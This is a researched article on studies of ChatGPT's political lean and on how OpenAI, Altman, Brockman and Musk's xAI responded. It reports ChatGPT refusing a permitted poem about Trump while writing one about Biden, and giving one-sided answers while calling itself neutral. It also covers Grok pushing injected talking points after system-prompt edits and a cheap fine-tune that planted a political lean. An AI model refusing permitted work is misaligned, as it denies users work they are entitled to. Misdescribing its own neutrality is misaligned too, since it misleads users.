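# How AI companies and technology leaders responded to findings of political bias in ChatGPT

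## What did David Rozado find in ChatGPT, and what could his tests show?

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. More than a million people tried it in the first five days, and some of them soon complained that its answers to contested political questions favoured the left. OpenAI responded in February 2023 with a public post on how its systems should behave. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later left, went on to build a rival chatbot called Grok.

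Many complaints of political bias in ChatGPT relied on a single screenshot each. David Rozado, an academic at a New Zealand polytechnic who had earlier studied bias in language software, tried to measure the bias instead. From December 2022 he gave ChatGPT online political quizzes, entered its answers on the quiz websites and published the scores.

### How a chatbot learns to answer, and how a quiz scores it

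A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Developers build a chatbot from one in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the internet. The resulting base model continues documents, which makes it awkward to talk to. It may follow a question with more questions. The second stage, fine-tuning, trains it to answer. For ChatGPT, reviewers following OpenAI's guidelines wrote sample answers for the model to imitate and ranked the model's own answers by quality. OpenAI then adjusted the model to produce answers more like those that ranked well.

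A political lean, meaning a consistent tilt towards one side on contested questions, could therefore come from the internet text, from the reviewers' own views, or from guidelines that sway reviewers who have no strong views.

A political orientation test is a questionnaire that places the respondent on a political scale. The Political Compass Test, which many researchers have given to chatbots, has 62 statements with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It scores the answers on two axes: economic (left to right) and social (libertarian to authoritarian).

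One of the test's 62 statements is "The freer the market, the freer the people." Without further instructions, a chatbot might reply with a paragraph on the merits of both views, which the website can't accept as an answer. Rozado therefore often ended a question with "please choose one of the following" and the list of permitted replies. ChatGPT answered "Disagree" to this statement, which moves the economic score towards the left, but only slightly because it is one reply among 62.

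When the journalist Rob Lownie put the same statement to ChatGPT for UnHerd (2022), it replied "Strongly disagree" and gave reasons. This answer leaned the same way as the earlier one but was stronger. Repeating a quiz can therefore produce a different score even when the model hasn't changed, which caught Rozado out later that month.

### Three rounds of testing

Rozado first tested ChatGPT on 5 and 6 December 2022, using the Political Compass Test, the Political Spectrum Quiz, the World's Smallest Political Quiz and the Political Typology Quiz of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *Where Does ChatGPT Fall on the Political Compass?* (2022) reports that all four placed ChatGPT on the left. Its answers opposed the death penalty and favoured abortion rights, a minimum wage, higher taxes on the rich and benefits for people who refuse to work. When Rozado asked directly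 about its politics, its replies described it as neutral. He objected more strongly to the pairing of left-leaning answers with claims of neutrality than to the lean itself.

Later in December he repeated the four tests on an updated version of ChatGPT, and three of the four results had moved towards the centre. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT has left-wing bias*, Rozado took this as a sign that OpenAI was steering the model towards neutrality, and he wrote approvingly of the change. (His later journal article gives the count as two of the four.)

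Rozado then gave the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT a much larger set of 15 tests, one of them in Spanish. Fourteen results leaned left, and the other, from the Nolan Test, was centrist. Rozado put the full transcripts online that month, and *Social Sciences* published the study in March as *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (2023). The January version refused to answer some of the Pew questions, so for that quiz Rozado reused his result from the 15 December version, which he had briefly thought more neutral. The 14 left-leaning results therefore consist of 13 from the January version and one from the December version.

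Rozado withdrew his December inference. He now described both earlier rounds as preliminary and based on too little data, and the change between them as a mild oscillation. The detailed results support him. The three original quizzes that he could repeat in January all placed ChatGPT on the left, and the Pew quiz had classed it as an "establishment liberal" in both December rounds.

Rozado could not tell from four quizzes whether OpenAI had decided to change ChatGPT or its replies had simply varied. He could do few retakes because the public had no automated access to ChatGPT, so he had to run the quizzes by hand, and OpenAI capped how many questions a user could ask. Even a real change in the model would not have revealed a motive, since the scores could have shifted as a side effect of, for example, training ChatGPT to hedge more on every subject. Detecting drift with any confidence takes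 a lot of repetition. In work described by Euronews (2025), Chinese researchers put the Compass questions to several OpenAI models more than 3,000 times each before they reported a rightward shift, and the models still stayed in the libertarian left.

The evidence that ChatGPT leaned left is much stronger than the evidence that OpenAI corrected the lean. *The political ideology of conversational AI*, a January 2023 paper by a German team, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte, reported on ChatGPT's replies to 630 political statements, counting repeats. There were 130 distinct statements: 62 from the Political Compass Test, and 38 German and 30 Dutch ones from voting advice applications, which are websites that match a voter's opinions to the parties' positions. The team put the German and Compass statements to ChatGPT six times, including once negated, once in reverse order and once in translation.

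On the German statements, ChatGPT's replies matched the Greens best, at 72.4%, and the nationalists worst, at 38.2%. The Greens came first or tied for first in all six runs. The Dutch green party also came first, and the Compass result was left-libertarian. This design has the advantage of comparing ChatGPT with real parties, whose vote shares are known. The German Greens, for example, won 14.8% of the vote in 2021.

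The study also gives a sense of how much the results vary by chance. When the team repeated the original prompts in the original order, the match with the Greens fell from 72.4% to 65.8%. A swing of that size doesn't obscure which side ChatGPT favours, but it makes it much harder to tell whether OpenAI adjusted something from one week to the next.

### RightWingGPT

Rozado next showed how little it takes to give a model a political lean on purpose. In a February 2023 post, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023), he described a model he had "half-jokingly" named RightWingGPT. He fine-tuned Davinci, an OpenAI model closely related to ChatGPT, on 354 right-leaning answers to political test questions and 224 longer answers partly inspired by conservative thinkers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. He used a second OpenAI model to reword the questions and enlarge the training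 set.

Computing for the new model cost less than $300, according to Rozado (2023) in *Danger in the Machine*, a brief for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank. The model scored right of centre on quizzes that he had kept out of its training material.

The experiment shows that fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, plus rewordings of them, can greatly shift a model's political leanings. Even a small, accidental tilt in OpenAI's fine-tuning material, unnoticed by anyone at the company, could therefore have a visible effect. The experiment does not imply that OpenAI deliberately trained ChatGPT to lean the opposite way.

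The brief also reported a test of OpenAI's automated filter for hateful text. Rozado gave the filter thousands of derogatory sentences about each of many groups, changing only the group's name. It was more likely to flag sentences about women than otherwise identical ones about men, and sentences about liberals than otherwise identical ones about conservatives. Forced-choice questions can't explain these differences, because the test had none. But the filter is separate from the chatbot, so the result is weak evidence about ChatGPT's own answers.

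### The objection to forced choice

Hardly anyone asks ChatGPT to choose one of four answers. If its political lean appears only when it has to choose this way, the lean may not matter much to users.

In August 2023 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* (2023), tested how much it matters whether ChatGPT has to choose from a list of answers. They were responding to a paper by Motoki and colleagues (2023), which had also used the Political Compass questions and reported that ChatGPT sided with Democrats. Narayanan and Kapoor asked ChatGPT for its opinion on the same 62 statements without making it choose from a list. GPT-4, the stronger of the two models then available in ChatGPT, declined to give an opinion on 52 and answered directly on only 5. GPT-3.5, which most people used because it was free, declined on 33 and answered directly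 on 24. When they required a multiple-choice answer, both models gave a direct one about 80% of the time.

Some of their criticism does not apply to Rozado's tests, because he typed his questions into ChatGPT itself. Motoki and colleagues had tested an older model that was no longer in ChatGPT, and had packed dozens of questions into a single prompt. The re-test also came seven months after Rozado's January round. By then OpenAI had said publicly that its reviewers train ChatGPT to avoid opinions on controversial political questions, so the August refusal rates may not have applied in January.

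The central point does apply, because "Please choose one of the following" draws out opinions that an ordinary user might never see. The German study has the same weakness, since it asked ChatGPT to answer "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". Forced answers can also be inconsistent. Brookings' *The politics of AI* reported tests from April 2023 in which some of GPT-4's answers contradicted each other. However, Narayanan and Kapoor did not conclude that ChatGPT was neutral. They thought that the bias worth worrying about would appear in open-ended conversation, and that outsiders could not measure it without data on how people use chatbots.

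Rozado's main reply came in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), for which he gave 11 tests to 24 chatbots from many developers, ten times each. Other researchers had by then compared the Political Compass Test to a spinning arrow when used on language models, implying that its results were unreliable. Rozado answered that the results consistently leaned the same way. Random answers to these tests produce a score near the centre, but the chatbots scored left of centre on nearly every test. Their scores also varied little between attempts, typically by about 7%, even though he had randomly changed the wording around the questions.

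This is a good argument that the results were not random, but it doesn't show how ChatGPT answers in ordinary use. Rozado accepted this, calling the worry about forced choice "more valid" and asking for studies of longer, freer answers.

For *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), Rozado had 20 chatbots write policy recommendations and comments on 290 public figures. He compared their vocabulary with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, and used a language model to label the politics of the recommendations and the warmth of the comments. The chatbots leaned left on all three measures. The vocabulary measure is open to doubt because phrases that Democrats favour, such as "health insurance", may just be more common in everyday English. The other two depend on the judgement of the grading model, which was itself made by OpenAI. Still, these measures have different weaknesses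 from the quizzes and show the same lean, which makes it hard to blame the lean on the multiple-choice format. They cannot show how the ChatGPT of January 2023 behaved in ordinary conversation, since Rozado ran them on later models.

Another problem with the quizzes, which has had less attention, is that each designer decides where the centre is, so a "left of centre" result partly reflects the test's design. ChatGPT scored as a centrist on the Nolan Test in January 2023, and a year later most of the 24 chatbots scored as moderates on it too. Rozado could not explain the discrepancy with the other tests and thought it deserved study. Because the other tests agree, the direction of the lean is fairly certain, but its size is much less certain.

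### Base models and fine-tuned models

In his 2024 study, Rozado also tested five base models alongside the chatbots. These models, from OpenAI's GPT-3 family and Meta's Llama 2 family, had been pre-trained but not fine-tuned. On the Political Compass Test, whose axes run from −10 to +10, the chatbots averaged −3.69 on the economic axis (left) and −4.19 on the social axis (libertarian), while the base models scored close to zero. Taken at face value, these results mean the lean comes from fine-tuning.

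The base models' scores near the centre are weak evidence of neutrality, because these models are very bad at taking quizzes. About 42% of their replies were invalid, against 11% for the chatbots. Rozado used another language model to match each reply to one of the permitted answers. When he checked a sample by hand, he agreed with the matches 93% of the time for chatbots but only 56% of the time for base models. Incoherent replies score much like random ones, which land near the centre. A base model could therefore score near zero because it was neutral, or because it leaned left but could not follow the questions.

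Rozado called the comparison suggestive but inconclusive. He left open the possibility that the lean comes from the pre-training text and appears only once fine-tuning, even if politically neutral, has taught the model to answer questions.

Rozado's 2025 work slightly strengthened the evidence that the lean begins in pre-training. On the three measures of free text, the base models leaned left, though more mildly than the chatbots. Fine-tuning may amplify an existing lean, or the base models may lean just as strongly but seem milder because their text is incoherent. Since 2022, Rozado had suspected that the lean came from text produced by news outlets and universities, whose staff are mostly on the left. By 2025 he was less sure. Judging by models whose developers disclose their training data, news articles, academic papers and Wikipedia make up only a minor part of it, and he called the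 origin of the base models' lean an open question.

Rozado consistently wrote that his results should not be taken as evidence that companies deliberately put political views into their models. The instructions given to reviewers, or the reviewers' own cultural norms, could introduce those views unintentionally. Other developers might also have passed on ChatGPT's views by fine-tuning their models on text it wrote, though he doubted that this could explain the results for all 24 models.

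## How did OpenAI and Sam Altman respond in early 2023?

On 1 February 2023, a Twitter post showed ChatGPT refusing to write a poem about Donald Trump's positive attributes, then writing one about Joe Biden's. The post had 29 million views within two days, according to Albergotti's (2023) Semafor report, *How ChatGPT inadvertently learned to avoid talking about Trump*. This much simpler comparison reached a far larger audience than ChatGPT's quiz scores, which Rozado had been publishing for nearly two months.

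ChatGPT declined one request, saying it was not programmed to produce content that is "partisan, biased or political in ...". In response to another, it wrote a poem praising Biden as "a leader with a heart so true". The USA Today article *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023) quotes both replies. Musk, who by then ran Twitter, responded, "It is a serious concern."

Other people got the same result. Henry Brechter of AllSides, which rates the political bias of news outlets, tried both requests on 31 January after seeing a Twitter post about the poems. AllSides' *Biased AI?* reports that ChatGPT praised Biden and refused to praise Trump. Reporters repeated the test in February for Fox Business' *Who's behind ChatGPT?* and got another refusal, though ChatGPT offered a poem that "objectively describes" Trump's impact. Brookings still found the difference in mid-April. By early May, ChatGPT would write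 about Trump as well. OpenAI may have fixed the fault deliberately, or a general update may have removed it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted about bias twice on 1 February. In one post, quoted by Fox Business, he acknowledged that ChatGPT had "shortcomings around bias", which he said OpenAI was working to improve. He spent the rest of the post criticizing attacks on his staff, writing that "directing hate at individual OAI employees because of this is appalling". People could hit him all they wanted, he wrote, but attacking others did not help the field advance. In the other post, he wrote that OpenAI was trying to make the default settings "more neutral" and to let users adjust the system "within broad bounds", but warned that this was "harder than it sounds" and would take time.

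Altman did not say which way the bias ran. Business Insider's *Sam Altman's big problem?* (2023) took him to mean mainly racist or sexist output, citing a formula in which ChatGPT treated airline passengers from Syria or Iraq as a greater security risk. But he promised more neutral defaults on the day the Trump poem spread, so he probably had politics in mind too. The same article noted that OpenAI had commercial reasons not to give conservatives everything they wanted. OpenAI had just announced a $20 monthly subscription and hoped to sell to large companies, which feared offensive output more than accusations of being "woke".

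### Why did ChatGPT refuse?

People who worked at OpenAI told Albergotti that they could not work out why ChatGPT would not answer certain questions, including some about Trump. Since the launch, the company's researchers had noticed what they called "refusals", cases where ChatGPT declined a request it should have fulfilled. Albergotti also heard that OpenAI had never written a rule or trained ChatGPT specifically to avoid Trump.

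He suggested that the cause was accidental. The people rating ChatGPT's answers would have marked down inflammatory ones, and a lot of the internet text about Trump is vitriolic, so the model could have learned to associate the name itself with inflammatory content. This is a guess, and staff at a company under attack had an obvious interest in an innocent explanation. It fits how fine-tuning works, since a model has to generalise from a limited number of rated answers and can pick up the wrong pattern. But it would not explain the left-leaning answers to Rozado's quizzes, which were mostly about policies and values.

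Alexander Zubatov, a conservative commentator who had been collecting examples since the launch, told Albergotti that ChatGPT's disclaimers looked "hard coded" and that someone seemed to be skewing its answers. Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* that OpenAI had "overcorrected". OpenAI wanted to avoid a repeat of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016 that soon began posting racial slurs. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told the newspaper that ChatGPT had learned in training to avoid charged topics and to take care with questions about marginalised groups.

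OpenAI could have deliberately trained ChatGPT to avoid giving offence and unintentionally made it more guarded with conservative requests than with liberal ones. The absence of a rule about Trump doesn't count against this, because general rules can have uneven effects.

### The post of 16 February

OpenAI gave a fuller answer two weeks later in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). OpenAI conceded that many of the complaints about biased or offensive answers were valid and had "uncovered real limitations of our systems", but also wrote that critics had some misconceptions about how those systems worked.

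OpenAI explained that building a model is more like training a dog than ordinary programming. During pre-training, the model picks up some of the biases in the internet text it learns from. Reviewers then rate sample answers during fine-tuning, following OpenAI's guidelines. Since nobody can anticipate every question, the guidelines describe broad categories, and the model generalises from the ratings. Some instructions were narrow, such as refusing illegal requests, while others were as loose as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". OpenAI also met its reviewers every week to answer questions and clarify the instructions.

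OpenAI's central denial was about intent. Its guidelines told reviewers not to favour any political group, it wrote, and any biases that emerged anyway were "bugs, not features". To back this up it published part of the guidelines. The Verge's *As conservatives criticize 'woke AI,' here are ChatGPT's rules for answering culture war queries* reprinted the instructions on "culture war" topics, a category that included abortion and transgender rights. Reviewers were to prefer answers that:

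- described the viewpoints of people and movements when a user asked about a controversial topic;
- supplied an argument for almost any position on request, unless it promoted something like genocide, slavery or terrorism;
- did not side with a political party or judge one group as good or bad.

The guidelines' example for the second instruction was a user asking for an argument for burning more fossil fuels, which ChatGPT was supposed to write "without qualifiers". But the commentator Alex Epstein had posted a screenshot of ChatGPT refusing almost exactly this request, and Fox Business confirmed the refusal in February.

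The written rule clearly did not cause the refusal, which supports OpenAI in one respect. But the mismatch also shows that a written rule is weak evidence of how the finished model behaves. Reviewers may have misapplied the instructions, or the model may have learned more from its training against harmful content than from the passage on arguments. Outsiders also could not see the unpublished guidelines or know what OpenAI told reviewers at the weekly meetings. The published rules make a deliberate policy of favouring the left less likely but do not rule it out.

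Boucher (2023), on a personal blog, found OpenAI's post frustrating because it promised transparency about intentions and progress, while he wanted to know about methods. He also thought it odd that the guidelines dated from July 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. However, Kopytoff (2023), in the Fortune article *'I can't answer that'*, reports that OpenAI updated the guidelines in December using what it had learned from the launch.

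The update came in the same month that ChatGPT appeared to shift towards the centre, a shift Rozado later discounted. Any effect the new guidelines had on ChatGPT's quiz answers was too small to show clearly in his January tests.

### OpenAI's three plans

OpenAI first promised to improve ChatGPT's default behaviour by reducing "both glaring and subtle biases". It admitted that ChatGPT sometimes refused requests it should accept and accepted ones it should refuse. It said it would give reviewers clearer instructions about bias and about "controversial figures and themes". The latter would cover the Trump poem, although OpenAI did not mention it. The company was also working on a way to publish aggregate demographic information about its reviewers, and it recognised that their views could be a source of bias.

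OpenAI's second plan was to let users customise ChatGPT's behaviour within limits, even if this meant output that others, "ourselves included", strongly disagreed with. OpenAI warned that taking this too far could help malicious users or produce "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs".

Customisation appeals to a company caught in a political argument because people who disagree about what a neutral answer is can each have the answer they prefer. NAB Amplify, a media-industry site, suspected that it might also shift criticism, and even lawsuits, from OpenAI to its users. But someone who never changes the settings still gets the default, so the default's political lean still matters. Somebody also has to set the limits on customisation. The Verge asked whether ChatGPT should argue on request that climate change is natural, and whether OpenAI should decide.

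OpenAI partly answered that question with its third plan, which was to have the public help decide both the defaults and the limits, because making all these decisions alone would break its commitment to avoid "undue concentration of power". It gave few details. OpenAI had begun asking for public comments on AI in education, was in the early stages of piloting consultations on how its systems behave, and was "exploring partnerships" with outside organisations that might audit its safety and policy work.

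### Was OpenAI responding to Rozado?

OpenAI's post didn't name any researchers or mention any political orientation tests. It attributed the complaints to users who had "shared outputs" they considered biased, which fits the viral screenshots better than Rozado's transcripts. But Rozado had shared outputs too, and The Washington Times (2023) mentioned both academics and reporters who had found bias.

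OpenAI had other reasons to publish that week. Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, had told a New York Times journalist that his wife did not love him, and Microsoft had published its own post about Bing's limitations on 15 February. In *Buzzy ChatGPT chatbot is so error-prone*, a Bloomberg report, Bass (2023) wrote that OpenAI was responding to reports of bias, errors and inappropriate behaviour by ChatGPT, and to wider criticism of the new search chatbots.

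OpenAI's plans for customisation predated the February row over the Trump poem. Altman had said in January that users should be able to write a few pages about their values and have the AI behave accordingly, "because it should be your AI". Albergotti also reported that OpenAI had been considering a personalised ChatGPT before the row. The row may still have made the company keener to announce the plans.

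OpenAI came closest to replying to Rozado through Campus Reform, a conservative American news site about universities. In *Q+A*, published there, Kearns interviewed Rozado about ChatGPT's political lean and asked OpenAI for comment. OpenAI sent a blog post explaining how it shapes ChatGPT's behaviour, and apparently nothing about his tests. The company does not seem to have named him in any public statement from this period.

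In the interview, Rozado called for independent experts to audit AI systems for political bias, with access to the training data, filters and design. OpenAI had raised the possibility of outside audits in its February post, but those would cover its "safety and policy efforts", a much vaguer subject. The two proposals are not similar enough to show that Rozado influenced the company.

### Brockman's admission and Altman's reported denial

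OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was blunter than Altman. In early March 2023, after Musk had confirmed plans for a rival chatbot, Brockman told The Information, a technology news site, "We made a mistake." He said the system "did not reflect the values we intended to be in there" (Business Today, 2023). He also thought OpenAI had been too slow to let users customise ChatGPT, though he still wanted some limits that would apply to every AI.

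Soon afterwards, at the South by Southwest conference in Texas, Brockman said that "people were right to criticize us". NAB Amplify quotes him as saying that OpenAI had wanted the system to treat all mainstream "sides" equally. Business Insider's *At SXSW, OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman tried to quell misinformation fears around ChatGPT* (2023) has "sites", which would make it a remark about sources of information. "Sides" makes better sense because he had just been answering complaints about political bias.

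Brockman conceded more than OpenAI had in February, but he didn't contradict it, because OpenAI had used "bug" to mean a system's failure to reflect its makers' values. The Information presented his remarks as a response to Musk and other critics. Rozado's brief for the Manhattan Institute cannot have prompted them, because the institute announced it a few days later, on 14 March (Manhattan Institute, 2023). Rozado's earlier results were already public and could have contributed, but Brockman is not known to have mentioned them.

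According to Fox News' *Lawmakers reveal AI concerns over 'future of humanity'*, Kat Cammack, a Republican member of Congress, raised ChatGPT's political bias with Altman at a briefing in May. She recalled him replying that the chatbot had no bias and was "50% Republican and 50% Democrat". If he said this, it is hard to reconcile with his admission three months earlier. But the account is second-hand, from a politician who was worried about the bias, and a short paraphrase could easily have left out a qualification, so his February posts are better evidence of his position.

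### What became of the promises?

Customisation was the promise OpenAI most clearly kept. In July 2023 it introduced custom instructions, a setting where users describe themselves and how they want ChatGPT to respond. In November it added GPTs, which Fortune (2023) described as custom ChatGPT-like models that users could create for their own purposes. Custom instructions were fairly close to what Altman had described in January, except that users could write a few paragraphs rather than a few pages.

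It is harder to tell when reviewers received clearer guidance, because OpenAI did not routinely publish their instructions. In May 2024, 15 months after the promise, it released the first draft of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024) was meant to guide researchers and the people who rate answers. It drew partly on documents already used in training, but OpenAI had not yet used the draft itself. The draft was a much fuller public statement of the company's intentions, but it did not show what OpenAI had told reviewers in the meantime.

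In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help decide how AI should behave. A year later it invited comments on the Model Spec for about two weeks. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that OpenAI had not said whether or how it would use the comments. OpenAI had said it believed in making decisions collectively, but funding experiments and collecting comments falls well short of that.

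It is unclear whether OpenAI ever published the demographic information about its reviewers. The figures could have shown whether the reviewers were unusually young, educated or concentrated in a few countries. They would not have settled the question of bias, since demographics are only a rough guide to political views and reviewers can follow instructions they disagree with.

It is also unclear what became of the proposed audits, which OpenAI had committed only to exploring. OpenAI later published measurements of ChatGPT's political bias in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, using an evaluation it had designed itself. Rozado had asked for outsiders with access to the training data to do this work.

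*Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* tested GPT-4 in August 2023 and found that it mostly declined to give political opinions, as OpenAI's guidelines intended. But nobody had run the same test on the January version, so the result can't show how much of this default behavior was new.

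## How did Elon Musk respond, from TruthGPT to Grok?

Musk at first praised ChatGPT, telling Altman in the days after its release that it was "scary good", according to the Associated Press article *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023). But before the end of December 2022 he had also accused OpenAI of "training AI to be woke", Zahn (2023) reported for ABC News in *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT'*.

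On 17 February 2023, the day after OpenAI published its post on how AI systems should behave, Musk tweeted "What we need is TruthGPT". He gave no reason in the tweet, which gHacks' *Elon Musk's latest project* reproduces. The timing suggests he was replying to OpenAI, but Bing's erratic behaviour was also in the news that week.

Musk formed a company called X.AI Corp. in Nevada on 9 March and described his plan for TruthGPT in an interview with the Fox News host Tucker Carlson, which aired on 17 April. Besides alleging political bias, he complained that OpenAI had become a closed, profit-making company allied with Microsoft, and said the world needed a third option in addition to OpenAI and Google, Gizmodo reported. Business Report's *Elon Musk says his new AI will prioritise 'maximum truth-seeking'* (2023) noted that he gave no detailed examples of the bias, so nothing in the interview links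 TruthGPT to Rozado's tests.

### From truth to safety

Musk argued that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be politically correct, which he said meant training it to lie. He told Carlson that training an AI to be deceptive was "a path to AI dystopia". He proposed instead a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that would try to understand the universe. According to Fox News, he thought this might be "the best path to safety", because such an AI would find humans interesting and so be unlikely to annihilate them.

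Musk's claim that political correctness is lying doesn't distinguish between several kinds of behaviour. A chatbot that declines to write a poem about Trump hasn't said anything false. An answer opposing the death penalty may be one-sided without being a lie, because no agreed fact settles whether the death penalty is right. Musk's charge best fits the cases where ChatGPT gave left-leaning answers and then described itself as neutral, which was the behaviour that had bothered Rozado most.

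Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, agreed with Musk that untruthful AI was a safety risk but told Zahn that tying the problem to political correctness was a mistake. Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI said of Musk, "I think what he means by 'truth' is 'agrees with me.'"

Even if Musk was right about lying, he still had to explain why a truthful AI would be safe, since an AI could tell the truth and still have goals that led it to kill people. He assumed that an AI built to seek the truth would be curious about the universe, find people more interesting than empty rock, and therefore keep them alive. In a Twitter discussion that July, he said that Earth is "vastly more interesting than Mars".

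The main objection is that an AI could be interested in people without caring about their welfare. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their research usually harms the flies. A curious AI might make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might also move on to another subject once it had learned enough about people, or decide that simulating them took fewer resources than keeping them alive.

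Alexander also doubted that anyone could build a maximally curious AI on purpose. Developers can reward an AI for behaving curiously, but many goals would produce the same behaviour in training. One of his examples is an AI that wants to know everything about every atom in the solar system. It might explore jungles and send probes to Neptune while weak, then destroy the solar system once strong enough, because empty space is easy to know completely.

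Musk preferred curiosity to explicit moral rules. If you program morality into an AI, he said, "you have to ask whose morality". He also worried about the "Waluigi effect", the idea that teaching an AI to be good also teaches it what being bad would involve, which makes it easy to flip from one to the other. The name comes from the villainous counterpart of the video-game character Luigi. Alexander sympathised with the worry about whose morality would win, but noted that Musk would still be choosing the AI's goal. He thought there was little evidence for the Waluigi effect, and that if it were real, a curious AI could flip too.

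Musk's safety argument is therefore weak, but that has little bearing on whether ChatGPT was biased. The argument concerns future systems far more powerful than a 2023 chatbot, and it would be no stronger even if a chatbot scored as centrist on every political quiz.

### Rozado tests Grok

Musk's company xAI released Grok to paying subscribers of X, formerly Twitter, on 8 December 2023. Rozado gave it the Political Compass Test and posted a chart of the results the same day. Grok scored in the left-libertarian quadrant, near ChatGPT but somewhat further left.

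Rozado said that Igor Babuschkin of xAI contacted him within minutes "with methodological questions and genuine interest on improving Grok". "That chart exaggerates the situation imo," Musk replied publicly, "but we are taking immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral." In a second reply, Musk said that the test did not seem accurate, that some of its questions were "outright ridiculous" and that many lacked nuance. One of his examples was the statement that what is good for the most successful corporations is ultimately good for everyone.

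Business Insider India's *Elon Musk vows to change his AI chatbot* (2023) includes both replies. It went online on the morning of 9 December in India, when it was still 8 December in the United States, so Musk criticised the test and promised to act on its result on the same day. The two replies are consistent if he thought the chart correctly showed the direction of Grok's political lean but not its extent.

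Rozado partly agreed with him. Oremus's *Elon Musk promised an anti-'woke' chatbot. It's not going as planned* reported that Rozado told the Washington Post the chart put Grok further left than some of his other tests did. But he stood by the broader finding. Marginal Revolution's *What is the political orientation of GROK?* (2023) quotes him as thinking it "clear" that Grok's answers to political questions were often left of centre.

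Musk's objection to the Political Compass Test has some merit, and it resembles other researchers' earlier objection to using forced-choice questions on ChatGPT. But if the test was a poor measure of political bias, that applies to ChatGPT's results as much as to Grok's.

Some conservative users who had hoped for an anti-woke AI were disappointed by Grok's answers. Some complained that it had answered "yes" when asked whether trans women are real women, or that it had endorsed diversity programmes. An anti-vaccine influencer objected that Grok had, correctly, called the link between vaccines and autism a debunked myth.

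### Musk's two explanations

On Wednesday 20 December, the Canadian psychologist Jordan Peterson posted that Grok was nearly as woke as ChatGPT. Musk had replied by 22 December. "Unfortunately, the Internet (on which it is trained), is overrun with woke nonsense," he wrote, adding that Grok was still in beta and would get better.

In April Musk had blamed OpenAI's programmers for ChatGPT's lean, but when Grok showed the same lean, he blamed the text it had learned from. Both explanations could be true. But if internet text was enough to tilt Grok even though its makers were trying to avoid that, it could also have tilted ChatGPT, which weakens the case that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to lie. Rozado told Oremus that the similarity was not very surprising, because the two companies had probably trained their models on similar text from the internet.

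The April explanation could still be true if Grok had inherited ChatGPT's political lean by training on text ChatGPT had written, but Musk did not argue this to Peterson.

By February 2025 Musk was blaming rival companies' programming for their models' political lean and the internet for his own model's. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* quotes a post in which he wrote that having the "woke mind virus" programmed into AI might be the biggest existential danger to humanity, and that this had happened to every AI except Grok. Even in Grok, he wrote, it was "tough to remove" because the internet contained so much woke content. He did not explain why the internet would not affect his rivals' models too.

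### What came of the "immediate action"?

Musk and X did not tell Oremus what they were doing to change Grok's politics. About two weeks after the launch, the Washington Post repeated some of the users' questions, and Grok still gave the answers that had annoyed those users.

Musk promised in February 2025 that a new model, Grok 3, would favour truth over "political correctness". Axios tested it for a day and, in *Musk's "based" Grok 3 takes the middle of the road* (2025), judged it "more mainstream than not", with some edgier wording and a greater tendency to present both sides. That spring, Rozado gave Grok 3 and other leading models four political orientation tests. *New results of state of the art LLMs* reported that the leading models still leaned left but that Grok 3 was closer to the centre on average.

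This is the best evidence that xAI moved Grok in the direction Musk had promised Rozado. But it came 16 months later and from a new model, so it is weak evidence about any action taken in December 2023. It also predates the changes that caused most of the argument over Grok.

### Changing Grok through its system prompt

Those changes were to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user's message. Someone with access can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, while retraining a model is slow and expensive.

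In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Babuschkin confirmed this and blamed an employee who had made the change without approval. The employee had worked at OpenAI and, according to Babuschkin, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. xAI reversed the change.

On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering questions about baseball salaries and the renaming of a streaming service. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt but did not name the person responsible. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, often posts about violence against white people there, so some people suspected him of making the change, though there is no direct evidence that he did. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports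 that xAI then promised to publish its system prompts, require a review of any change and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

Musk's own complaints led to the next changes, which xAI made openly. In June Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that this was correct. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and said he would use the chatbot to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", correcting errors and filling gaps. According to PolitiFact, he also asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use as training material.

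On 6 July xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described an answer in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation.

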